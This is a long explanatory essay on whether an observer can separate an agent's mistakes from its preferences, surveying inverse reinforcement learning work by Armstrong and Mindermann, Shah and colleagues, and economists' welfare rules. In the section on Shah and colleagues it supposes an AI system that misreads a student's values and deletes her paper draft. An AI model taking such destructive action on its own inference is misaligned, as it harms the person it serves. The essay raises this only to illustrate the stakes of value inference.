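Jarrett and colleagues study a similar stopping problem in medicine. A simulated doctor must decide whether a patient is ill, and half of the patients are. Each test is right 70 per cent of the time and subtracts 1 from the doctor's reward. A correct diagnosis adds 10 and a wrong one subtracts 36. After two positive tests the probability of illness is 84 per cent, and after three it is 93 per cent. A doctor without biases waits for the third positive test before diagnosing illness.

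Two simulated doctors each make a diagnosis after the second test. One overreacts to test results and is surer than she should be. The other reads the results correctly but settles for less evidence. Standard IRL assumes that both are rational, so it attributes their early diagnoses to their values. It infers that the first doctor considers a wrong diagnosis about 2.7 times as bad as a correct one is good, and that the second considers it about 2.6 times as bad. The true figure for both is 3.6. An observer would conclude that both doctors care too little about mistakes, and couldn't tell that they have different problems.

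Jarrett and colleagues' method, inverse decision modelling, can tell the doctors apart. It assigns an agent penalties for three kinds of mental effort: departing from its default actions, letting its picture of the world depart from the neutral evidence, and revising its beliefs. The observer then infers the size of each penalty. The overconfident doctor has a small penalty for a distorted picture of the tests, while the other has a large penalty for changing her mind. But the method was given the true values of right and wrong diagnoses, and inferred only the biases.

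They also applied it to records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, where doctors decided whether to order brain scans. The inferred penalty for a distorted picture was 3.9 for all patients together, 602 for patients with a genetic risk factor, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75. A higher penalty means less optimism, so the doctors appeared more cautious with these groups. But Jarrett and colleagues set the cost of a scan and the value of certainty in advance, using the same figures for every patient. If the doctors thought it worse to miss dementia in an older patient, the records could reflect their values rather than their optimism.

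## Can behaviour alone separate mistakes from preferences?

The observers in these studies could tell mistakes from preferences because they knew or assumed one of the two in advance. Reddy and colleagues first watched people do tasks with known rewards, and Jarrett and colleagues chose the value of a correct diagnosis themselves. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that an observer who knows neither what an agent wants nor how well it plans could not infer both from its behaviour, even if she knew everything the agent would ever do and preferred simple explanations.

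### A planner for every reward

In their setting, rewards lie between −1 and 1. The planner p contains all the agent's skill, biases and blind spots, and p(R) is the policy it returns for the reward function R. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π, so an agent with that planner and reward function would behave exactly as the observed agent does.

Suppose Ann takes an apple every morning from a bowl of apples and bananas. She may like apples better and choose well. She may like bananas better but reliably pick the fruit she likes less. Or she may not care, and take apples out of habit. Her behaviour is compatible with all three explanations.

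Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, they let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R. They call this proof trivial, but the theorem means that Ann's behaviour rules out no reward function. Her behaviour also rules out few planners, since any planner that returns π for at least one reward function belongs to a compatible pair.

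Bayesian IRL needs a planner too, and an observer who doesn't know which one to assume has to average over them:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

An observer can't separate an agent's mistakes from its preferences using behaviour alone. She also needs P(p), the plausibility she assigns to each planner, or way of turning preferences into actions, before she sees the agent act. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without an extra assumption.

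These arguments assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, so further watching would teach her nothing. Real observers know much less. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how much uncertainty an agent's behaviour leaves about its model of the world, and therefore about what it might do in new conditions. Resolving that uncertainty would still not show the observer which of the agent's choices were mistakes. Changing the environment can reduce some of the ambiguity that exists even for perfect agents, but it cannot rule out a planner that ignores rewards, because such a planner can produce the agent's policy in every new environment too.

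### An agent with three buttons

*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (Armstrong, 2017) illustrates the problem with an agent called H, whose complete program is only a few lines long. H can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and someone else can press a third, X. H starts by pressing B(0) every turn. Whenever someone presses X, H switches to its other button. After a large number of turns, H shuts off.

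Armstrong describes three reward functions that H might have, each with a different explanation of X. The last column shows what someone who wants to help H should do in each case.

| What H values | What X does to H | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| Presses of B(0) | Overrides its wishes, like forced brain surgery | Never press X |
| Presses of B(1) | Frees it from a constraint, like a tiresome social obligation | Press X once, at the start |
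| B(0) before X, B(1) after it, and so on | Changes which button it enjoys | Either, since H is always satisfied |

H behaves the same way in all three cases. The helper knows H's whole program but still can't tell whether pressing X would rescue H, harm it or make no difference.

Several commenters objected that H is too simple to have values at all. One compared it to a pen with a button that retracts the tip, and asked what the pen's preferences were. Armstrong replied that many human values resemble H, because people can be swayed by considerations they are not sure are relevant. Another commenter suggested chess programs as a clearer example, such as one that prefers to keep its bishops. But a program that protects its bishops may prefer keeping them, or it may prefer winning and overrate bishops because of a programming error.

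Advertising raises the same question as button X. If someone sees an advert and then buys the product, she may have learned about something she wanted, or the advert may have manipulated her. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an action overrides a person's preferences when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves her own reward function badly. This definition makes sense, but an observer can apply it only after choosing a planner-reward pair. An observer who assumes that people are always rational will never find that an advert manipulated anyone.

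### What a wrong guess can lose

Suppose an assistant chooses Ann's breakfast for 30 days. Each day, the fruit she prefers is worth 1 to her and the other is worth −1, but the assistant doesn't know whether she prefers apples or bananas. If it serves only apples and she prefers bananas, she gets −30 when she could have had 30, a regret of 60. If it alternates, she gets 0 whichever she prefers, a regret of 30. No plan can guarantee a regret below 30, because replacing a banana with an apple reduces the regret if she prefers apples and increases it by the same amount if she prefers bananas.

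Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a general result of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Adapted to Ann, the proof needs only a reward function R and its negative, −R. Let M be the highest total reward that any policy could achieve under R, m the lowest, and V the total that the assistant's policy achieves. The assistant's regret under R is M − V. Under −R, the best achievable total is −m and the assistant gets −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. The largest regret that any policy could have under R is M − m. If R is the reward function for which this gap is widest, the assistant's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

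Everitt and colleagues studied a robot that sees its rewards through a faulty sensor. The robot gets the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower. The shower may be that good, or the water may have short-circuited the sensor. If the robot bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes may be the faulty one. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's behaviour as a similar signal, one that imperfect planning may have distorted. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a related theorem. If an agent doesn't know which of two states is valuable, it can do no better in the worst case than alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value.

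This bound covers only the worst case. An assistant that gave −R a probability of one in a million would expect to lose very little. But Ann's behaviour fits both reward functions equally well, so the assistant would have to get that probability from some other source. Everitt and colleagues say their theorem is unsurprising, because if any distortion is possible, what the robot observes has effectively no connection to the truth.

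### Why a simple explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they can use Occam's razor to choose the simplest. The main result of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is that this rule does not necessarily favour a sensible explanation of Ann's behaviour over a planner that ignores her wishes and returns her exact policy, even though such a planner looks contrived.

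They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then construct three pairs that they call degenerate:

- *An indifferent planner with zero reward.* The planner returns π whatever reward function it receives, and the reward is always 0. Ann wants nothing and just behaves as she does.
- *A greedy planner with a reward for doing what was done.* The reward is 1 if Ann takes the action that π prescribes and 0 if she takes any other. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, which is always the one that π prescribes. Ann wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake.
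- *The negated twin of the greedy pair.* The reward is −1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Ann does the worst possible thing every time.

All three pairs reproduce Ann's behaviour exactly, and they are also short. Suppose the shortest compatible pair takes a million bits to write down. Running its planner on its reward function gives π, and turning π into any of the three degenerate pairs takes only a few more instructions. The greedy planner, for example, needs a loop that compares the rewards of the available actions. If all the extra instructions take 200 bits, each degenerate pair can be described in at most 1,000,200 bits, however complicated Ann's behaviour is.

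This overhead depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the character "0" stands for Ann's true planner and reward function, and all other pairs take very long programs. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language c-reasonable if the conversions they use never add more than c bits. For such a language, they prove that the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair. They argue, but do not prove, that ordinary languages meet this condition for a small c, and there is no settled definition of a reasonable language. Their argument is still persuasive, because the conversions are short in most languages programmers use, and someone would already need to know Ann's values to design a language like the one above.

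Counting running time as well as program length does not seem to help. The greedy planner has to compute π once for each available action, so with four actions it takes about four times as much computation. This adds only 2 bits under one standard measure, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that all three degenerate pairs stay close to the minimum under two such measures, provided that planners have access to the program that computes the reward. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because the greedy planner and the zero reward are both about as simple as possible.

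### The same behaviour with opposite values

Any explanation of an agent has a negated twin, including the correct one. For a planner p, define −p as the planner that flips the sign of whatever reward function it receives and then does what p would do. If −p receives −R, the two minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Someone who jumps out of the way of a car may want to live and know how to avoid being hit, or she may want the car to hit her but be so consistently wrong about how to make that happen that she always does the opposite.

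Nobody believes the second explanation, but adding or removing two minus signs barely changes the length of the description. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that in a c-reasonable language the descriptions of the two explanations differ in length by at most c bits. This result is more troubling than the one about the degenerate pairs because it holds however sensible the original explanation was. An assistant that chose the wrong explanation would also work directly against the person it was meant to help.

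### Is the sensible explanation longer?

To show that Occam's razor would choose a degenerate pair over a sensible one, Armstrong and Mindermann need a further claim, that any pair people would find reasonable is much longer than the shortest one. They call this a conjecture and give three reasons for it. They need it because each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability under the usual simplicity prior. If the sensible pair were the shortest and the degenerate pairs were 20 bits longer, the observer would favour the sensible one by about a million to one.

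The first is that a sensible pair contains a lot of information about biases. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to specify how strong this anchoring effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The second is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The third is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of reading values from behaviour without finding one.

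The first reason is weak. If the anchoring effect changes what Ann pays, her policy already contains how strong the effect is for each product, so any compatible pair of planner and values must be complex enough to reproduce it. The shortest program for Ann's behaviour might work by running her real planner on her real values. If so, the sensible pair would be about as short as her policy. The third reason is suggestive at best, since physicists also took a long time to find simple laws.

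There is some reason to think that behaviour alone cannot separate mistakes from preferences. If two people know everything an agent would ever do and still disagree about which of its choices were mistakes, at least one of them is relying on something that is not in its behaviour. An account that sides with one of them therefore needs extra information. The argument isn't quite conclusive, because one of them might just be reasoning badly.

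A critic could also object that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting point and a single law under which everything that happened had to happen. This is about as short as any other explanation that yields the whole history, yet few people reject simplicity in physics for that reason. The comparison is partly fair, but physicists can use simplicity to predict new observations, while the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting has none left to predict. She needs to divide the behaviour into values and errors, and a program could produce all of the behaviour without containing that division.

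### Unlimited data and computing power

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants and represent it in some reasonable way, not necessarily as a reward function. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes every practical obstacle, but he considers it wide open.

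Christiano argues that an observer who wants to improve on an agent's decisions needs more than an accurate model of her behaviour. A perfectly accurate model of a chess player makes all of her blunders, so a program that copied it would play exactly as well as she does. To play better on her behalf, the program has to know which of her moves to keep and which to correct. For Christiano, modelling her errors is therefore the main part of the problem, and accuracy, the usual measure of a good model in machine learning, gives no guidance on how to do it.

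Separating mistakes from preferences is manageable in chess, because everyone knows the aim is to win. Christiano thinks simple error models also work for tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. A planner who leaves a wide green space in the middle of a city may have misjudged the demand for housing, or may value the park more than the housing.

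He also doubts that a better understanding of the brain would settle the question. He suggests that the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which is not the answer people hoped for. Cognitive science might also show that the question is not well defined. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that inference from behaviour alone is fundamentally underdetermined and trains its model on behaviour whose rewards are already known.

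### Biases that recur across tasks

People recognise some biases quite easily in everyday life. For example, anchoring on their social security number can affect what people pay for many unrelated products, and it would be strange if they had a separate preference, for each product, that the price match that number. This suggests looking for a single planner that explains behaviour in many tasks, with a different reward function for each task.

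Suppose an agent looks three steps ahead in 20 mazes and has a different favourite exit in each. An observer can explain its behaviour with one planner and 20 short reward functions, each of which names an exit. In the 21st maze the agent has a new favourite. An indifferent planner built from the first 20 mazes will fail there, because it can't respond to a change in what the agent wants. A greedy planner can still fit, but its reward function would have to specify the right move on every square. Even the shortest way to do that, probably by describing a three-step search for the new exit, is longer than naming the exit. So the observer can exclude these degenerate pairs of planner and reward function if she insists on a planner that keeps the reward functions for new tasks short.

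This is real progress, but it depends on two added assumptions, that the agent's goals are simple and that its life can be divided into tasks across which its goals change but its way of planning doesn't. The second assumption is reasonable for mazes, but less clearly so for a person choosing between her career and her family, who may plan differently because she cares more about one of them.

Flipping the sign of the planner and of all 21 reward functions gives another explanation that fits the behaviour in every maze. It is also about as simple, since "avoid the orange exit" is about as short as "reach the orange exit". The observer could rule it out by assuming that agents are closer to rational than to perfectly irrational, at least in easy tasks.

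A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a weaker assumption, that agents learn. In the commenter's example, a small child faces a cupcake and a cricket, eats the cricket and cries. By the fiftieth time, the child reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. The child may have preferred cupcakes all along and learned to choose them, but the same behaviour also fits a child who wants crickets and gets steadily worse at choosing them. To rule out the second explanation, an observer has to assume that practice generally makes people better at satisfying their preferences. That assumption is very plausible, but the observer can't infer it from the child's behaviour.

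### What people say about their own mistakes

Another test is whether someone would give up a habit if she could. If Ann would accept a treatment that removed her craving for donuts, that suggests she did not endorse the craving. Beth made this kind of decision when she took a detour around the donut shop.

However, a complete policy already includes everything Ann would say and every treatment she would accept. Every compatible pair reproduces her answers, so hearing them makes no pair less likely. Her answer favours one explanation only if the observer assumes that Ann knows what she wants and is more sincere when she talks about donuts than when she buys one. These assumptions often hold, but a patient may tell her doctor that she wants to drink less because she knows the doctor expects to hear it, and her drinking may then be better evidence of what she wants.

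People's judgements of their own rationality can also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky (1974) on the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices conflict with standard decision theory. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If Ann would refuse the treatment in the morning and accept it after a persuasive conversation, the observer needs a reason to count one answer as more authentic than the other.

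### Looking inside the agent

Besides behaviour, an observer might have evidence of how an agent reaches its decisions. Two agents with the same policy may work differently inside, and this evidence might show which of their actions were errors.

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker player with a full house. Her opponent Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he is betting very confidently. She calls instead of folding. Perhaps she wants to win the money and trusts the odds. Or perhaps she wants Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him by flattering his ego, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the four tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, and both lead her to call.

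The observer could tell the difference by reading the player's program. In one version, the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the result is above one half. In the other, it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if the result is below one half. But this extra evidence helps only if the observer knows what the numbers stand for. If the number in the second program is actually *Bob's* chance of winning, the player calls when she expects to beat him, so she wants the money after all.

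The same problem would arise with a model of the brain. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless the observer could also work out the person's beliefs, preferences and biases from a snapshot of the model.

A more pointed objection is that Armstrong and Mindermann compare the lengths of descriptions, but a physical person who skilfully pursues good outcomes might be simpler to build than their negated twin, who pursues bad outcomes with perfectly reversed skill. A ball, for example, rolls downhill without a mechanism that turns the landscape upside down and then climbs it. If brains are like this, an observer who knew how they worked might have grounds for preferring one twin.

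This seems right when the twins would be two different machines. But the observer has only one brain to examine and must decide whether a strong signal in some circuit means that the person wants something or wants to avoid it. If strong signals went with smiling and weak ones with crying, most people would find the answer obvious, because they assume that people smile when they get what they want.

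### Is a preference a fact about the agent?

Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, responds to the objection about physical people by denying that there are preferences to discover. He argues that "agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation that an observer places on A for some purpose. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which someone predicts an object's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. Treating an object as a collection of atoms works well for planets, but treating AlphaZero as an agent that wants to win better predicts the result of a game of Go.

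In Armstrong's preference stance, the observer instead wants to know what would satisfy the agent, and the interpretation that predicts best may not be a good guide to that. People usually don't notice the difference between predicting behaviour and identifying goals because empathy lets them do both at once. He compares this to the old belief that thunder means Thor is angry. Humans find an angry god easy to imagine, but for anyone without human instincts it is a far more complicated explanation than electromagnetism. A superintelligent AI that predicted human behaviour perfectly might therefore conclude that humans are fully rational, and Armstrong says that "it would not be wrong".

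Other philosophers think that successful interpretation tells us something about the agent itself. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if explaining a system as an agent is useful, and perhaps indispensable, this is good evidence that it is one. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes pure interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs people can interpret it as having. This might imply that thermometers have beliefs, so Dennett adds the condition that talk of beliefs and desires must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

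Dennett's condition gives a good answer to the people who compared H to a pen. H's program is so short that describing its desires explains nothing more, so there is no need to ask which button it really wants to press. Nobody could predict Ann's behaviour from her atoms, so the condition supports the claim that she has preferences. But it doesn't help to identify them, because her compatible pairs all predict the same behaviour.

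Someone who believes there is a fact to find can point out that the pairs have different implications for changes *inside* the agent. If an illness made Ann dislike apples, an observer who thinks she chooses well would expect her to switch to bananas, while one who accepts the indifferent planner would expect no change. So if some part of Ann's brain plays the role of a reward function, altering it could rule out the indifferent planner. This test would not rule out the negated twin, which predicts the same switch.

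The two views differ most when observers disagree. Suppose two friends know Ann equally well. One says she overworks because she is afraid to stop, and the other says she loves her job. If her preferences are a fact about her, at least one friend is wrong, even if no evidence could show which. If preferences are an interpretation, both accounts may fit everything about her, and what the friends really disagree about is how to treat her.

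## What further evidence or assumptions settle the question?

Someone who has to serve Ann breakfast must choose between the explanations of her behaviour, whether or not there is a fact about what she prefers. Her behaviour alone isn't enough to choose between them, so the observer needs an extra assumption, or further evidence that can't be interpreted without one.

### Watching tasks with a known goal

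*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects to finish it in two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long work takes can conclude that the student wanted to finish on time. One who blames impatience instead might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An AI system with that belief could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

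Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, to avoid guessing the agent's bias. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. In the first version, the observer knows the rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks. She trains the network to match the agent's policies on those tasks. Then she freezes it and, for each of the other 1,000 tasks, looks for a reward function that makes the network behave as the agent did. In the second version, she knows none of the rewards but assumes that the agent is close to optimal. She first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the agent's behaviour. Both versions assume that the agent plans the same way in similar tasks.

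The agents were simulated in 14-by-14 grids where seven squares had a reward or a penalty. Some planned perfectly, some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation or took detours to avoid it, and some misjudged how likely a move was to go wrong. Six agents chose without noise, and six more were noisy versions of the same types. The score is the share of the best possible reward that a perfect planner would collect if it followed the inferred reward function.

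| What the observer does | Average score over 12 agents |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns the planner, starting from a perfect one | 86.4% |
| Learns the planner with no starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows what we would expect from the impossibility theorem. The version with no starting point scored 2.6 per cent for each of the twelve agents, so its inferred rewards seem to have had little to do with what the agents wanted. Yet it predicted behaviour best. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it predicted 72 per cent of the perfect agent's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from a perfect planner. An observer who chose the method with the best predictions would therefore pick the one that had learned almost nothing about the agent's values.

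Shah and colleagues seem too pessimistic in thinking that the network's imprecision outweighs the benefit of learning the agent's bias. They base this on the results with a perfect agent, where an exact planning algorithm recovered 98 per cent of the reward and the network trained on known rewards only 87 per cent. Over all twelve agents, the exact algorithm averaged only 72 per cent, because it did very badly with several of the noisy ones. But the test was also lenient. A perfect planner can score well if it knows only which square is best, since it can go there and stay, and even a biased agent's behaviour usually reveals that square.

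*Supervised Reward Inference* describes a later method that trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without learning a planner. On the same grids, it did at least as well as learning the planner from known rewards, for every type of agent. It also worked with a simulated robot arm that reached for a point systematically offset from its target, in the extreme case the target's mirror image. In that case the arm is close to a real negated twin, and an observer who has seen it miss known targets can correct for the reversal. Known goals also rule out the indifferent planner.

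But the method needs a lot of examples. The main robot experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward. The new behaviour also has to come from the same kind of agent as the examples did, acting in the same way.

Even when the goal is known, the observer can misidentify the bias. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) considers a game in which people repeatedly choose between two options that pay off with unknown probabilities. Psychologists often fit a model in which each result moves a person's estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards that result, with separate fractions for good and bad news. From these fits they have concluded that people learn too much from good news and from results that confirm their choices. But fitting the same model to a simulated agent that follows Bayes' rule exactly produces the same apparent biases.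 A Bayesian agent that starts with no idea of the odds moves its estimate a third of the way towards the first result and only a twelfth of the way towards the tenth. The fitted model cannot represent this slowdown because its fractions are fixed, so the slowdown appears in the fit as bias.

The hardest step is moving from tasks with known goals to the rest of life. An experimenter can pay Ann for each correct answer and reasonably assume that she wants the money, but nobody can assign her a goal when she chooses a career. Shah and colleagues also think people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) takes a small step towards realism by recovering attentional biases in traffic scenes recorded on real roads. However, the drivers' behaviour was simulated and their rewards were known, and the researchers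 leave joint inference of rewards and biases to future work.

### Trusting only the choices that agree

Economists who judge policies by what people want can rarely set people's goals either. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), Bernheim and Rangel propose relying on whatever is consistent in a person's choices and leaving the rest undecided. Under their rule, x is better than y for a person who never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. The circumstances include anything that may affect the choice but that a planner acting for the person would not count as part of the outcome, such as the order of the options, the default or the time of the decision.

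The rule can't rank options in a loop as long as Ann would pick something from any menu. If it ranked apples above bananas, bananas above cherries and cherries above apples, she couldn't choose anything from a bowl of all three, because each fruit would rank below another one in the bowl. Suppose her choices between pairs form this loop, but she takes the apple when all three are there. She has chosen an apple with a cherry available, so the rule no longer ranks cherries above apples, though it still ranks apples above bananas and bananas above cherries.

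Bernheim and Rangel also show that if Ann picks x from a menu in any circumstances that the observer counts as relevant, their rule ranks nothing on that menu above x. Any other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs of options. Suppose the most Ann will pay for a box of chocolates varies from 10 to 15 dollars depending on an irrelevant number. The rule implies that she is better off buying the box at 8 dollars and better off keeping her money at 17, but it doesn't rank the two options at 12.

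In other cases it matters more that the rule doesn't rank the options. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but leaves with nothing when there are thirty. Perhaps buying nothing is her best option when there are thirty, since she chose it, or perhaps the number of flavours overwhelmed her and she would still like the strawberry. The rule allows both interpretations. It also doesn't settle which option is better for employees who stay out of a retirement plan when they have to sign up and stay in when they have to opt out.

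The rule also misses any mistake that people make every time. Before the strike, it would have ranked some London commuters' usual route above a faster one, and after they switched, it would have ranked neither route above the other. Bernheim and Rangel allow the observer to discard choices made when someone was confused or manipulated, but she then needs a separate account of what confusion is. The rule doesn't refute the negated twin either. It avoids the question by treating choices as the standard of welfare instead of as evidence of something behind them.

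### Adding a theory of error

*Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2012) assumes that an agent has a true ranking of the options, which may differ from the rankings her behaviour shows. The observer starts with a theory of how the agent goes wrong. For each possible true ranking, the theory lists all the rankings that her behaviour could show. The observer keeps the possible true rankings whose lists include every ranking observed.

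Suppose Ann always looks at fruit in alphabetical order. On Mondays she takes a cherry if there is one and otherwise an apple. On Fridays she takes an apple if there is one and otherwise a cherry. She takes a banana only when there is nothing else. Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks apples and cherries above bananas but does not rank them against each other.

Suppose the observer believes that Ann takes the first fruit that is good enough, and goes back for the best one if none is. On Mondays she passes over the apple to reach the cherry, so the apple is not good enough and the cherry is better. On Fridays she may have lower standards and stop at the apple. Under this theory, the only ranking that fits her choices is cherry, apple, banana. Her choices can also rule out a theory. If Ann took the last fruit she looked at whenever none was good enough, she would take the banana from a bowl of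 apples and bananas on Mondays, but she takes the apple.

A theory of error can even imply that Ann's true preference is the opposite of the one she shows every time. Suppose she ranks four fruits on two occasions, first as cherry, banana, apple, date and then as date, banana, apple, cherry. Both times she puts bananas above apples. Suppose also that when she mistakenly swaps two fruits, she reverses the order of any fruits that truly lie between them. Rubinstein and Salant show that only two true rankings then fit: cherry, apple, banana, date; and date, apple, banana, cherry. Both put apples above bananas.

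Using a theory to resolve conflicts is much more informative than leaving them undecided, and riskier for the same reason. If the theory is wrong, the observer may give Ann the opposite of what she wants, even when all her choices correctly indicate what that is. Her choices can eliminate some theories, but an observer who allowed every possible theory would again have to leave the conflicts undecided.

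### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the idea that Ann has a true ranking which her errors distort. Many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly, an approach the paper calls "preference purification". Infante and colleagues argue that this approach implicitly divides a person into a rational agent and a psychological shell that traps it, a model they consider "psychologically and philosophically problematic".

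Suppose Ann takes whichever fruit is nearest. An economist might ask which fruit she would take if position had no effect on her. If position is all that decides her choice, she would then have no reason to take either fruit, and better reasoning would not give her one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values instead of having them ready-made.

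One possible defence is that purification doesn't assume an inner agent and requires only that Ann's preferences be consistent. If her preferences among three fruits form a loop, she can see that she must give up at least one of them. This seems right, but consistency doesn't determine which one, because giving up any of the three would remove the loop. The objection is also weaker when a person has a clear aim beyond the choice itself. A commuter who wants to get to work quickly but takes the slower route has made a mistake, and we can say so without imagining a perfect reasoner inside her.

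### Asking the agent

Ann could also say which of her choices were mistakes. But regret is an unreliable sign of a mistake, since people regret bad luck as well as bad judgement. Someone who takes a bet with a 90 per cent chance of winning and loses may wish she hadn't taken it, although she chose well.

Corrections are more useful if the observer knows how reliable they are. Suppose Ann points at a banana and then says she meant the apple. If her pointing is right 70 per cent of the time and her words 90 per cent, and the errors are independent, the odds that she wants the apple are (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.7), or about 3.9 to 1. If both were equally reliable, the odds would be even. The observer could estimate these figures from tasks with a known goal, but would have to assume that Ann is equally reliable when the goal is her own.

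In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong proposes counting something as a bias only if the person herself would disown it. She might disown a cause of her decisions, such as a prejudice, or want her decisions to have a property they lack, such as consistency over time. This would stop an observer from counting her unusual tastes as biases just because he considers them irrational. Taking people at their word also rules out the negated twin, who would have to be insincere whenever she said she was glad the car had missed her.

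People's words, choices and wishes about their own preferences often conflict. Armstrong's examples include people who put off tasks they would prefer to get on with, people who are prejudiced without wanting to be or knowing that they are, and young people who don't want the preferences they can expect to have in old age. An addict may say that she wants to continue and act accordingly, though before she became addicted she would have said and done the opposite. Her words agree with her behaviour at both times, so trusting one over the other does not help.

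Armstrong's provisional answer is that preferences about preferences take priority over the ones they concern, but he also shows why one level may not be enough. In a joke, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie instead of blueberry, then switches to blueberry when the waitress adds that there is also cherry. Most people would want to follow the principle that an extra option they don't choose shouldn't change their choice between the others. But a polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake breaks this principle, because she takes the medium slice when there is a large one and the small slice when the large one is gone. She would probably stand by both choices, so she needs a further preference that exempts good manners from the principle. Armstrong limits the number of levels because a longer series might never settle, and he admits he doesn't know how to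 weigh the levels against each other. For example, someone may want to stop procrastinating, but not if it makes her less imaginative.

The observer can also influence the answers. Ann may say yes if asked whether she wants to be free to eat what she enjoys, and no if asked whether she wants her cravings to run her life. These answers support opposite conclusions about donuts. Armstrong suggests that an AI system should work from a person's behaviour over the past year, which it can no longer affect. But people seldom volunteer preferences about their preferences, so the system would have to estimate what Ann would have said if asked, and its choice of questions could still influence those estimated answers.

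### Looking for what the agent is good at

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a rule that needs no testimony. In online discussions with Christiano and others, she suggested attributing to an agent the utility function at which it is most clearly better than a random agent. In one version, the observer picks the U that maximises

P(the agent scores higher on U than a random agent does)

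Suppose Ann takes an apple on 27 mornings out of 30 and a banana on the other three, and that a random agent chooses between them by tossing a coin each morning. If apples are better, only about one random agent in 237,000 does as well as Ann. If bananas are better, she beats only one in 2.3 million. If nothing matters to her, everyone ties and she beats nobody. So the rule excludes both the indifferent planner and the negated twin. In general, if Ann beats 90 per cent of random agents on some utility function, she can beat at most 10 per cent on its negative.

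The rule does not exclude the greedy planner, whose utility function gives a point for each morning the agent does exactly what Ann did. Ann gets the maximum score, which only about one random agent in a billion matches, so the rule ranks this explanation above a liking for apples. In response to a similar objection, Kosoy said that her utility functions apply to whole possible universes, not to single choices. But a universe includes Ann's breakfasts, so a utility function can still reward the universe in which she eats exactly what she ate.

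Kosoy also suggested giving more weight to simple utility functions, which helps somewhat. One way is to score explanations in bits, with one bit for each halving of the share of random agents who match Ann. The explanation that copies her behaviour exactly then scores about 12 bits more than a liking for apples. But its description has to specify the three banana mornings, out of 4,060 possible sets of three, which also takes about 12 bits. The two explanations are then nearly level, and the few extra bits needed to say that there are exceptions at all would favour apples.

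Now suppose that the bananas were on top on those three mornings. The exceptions then take far fewer bits to describe, so by this rule the observer should conclude that Ann wanted bananas on those days. An observer who follows the rule will therefore recognise scattered mistakes but take regular ones for preferences, although the regular ones are the most important to recognise.

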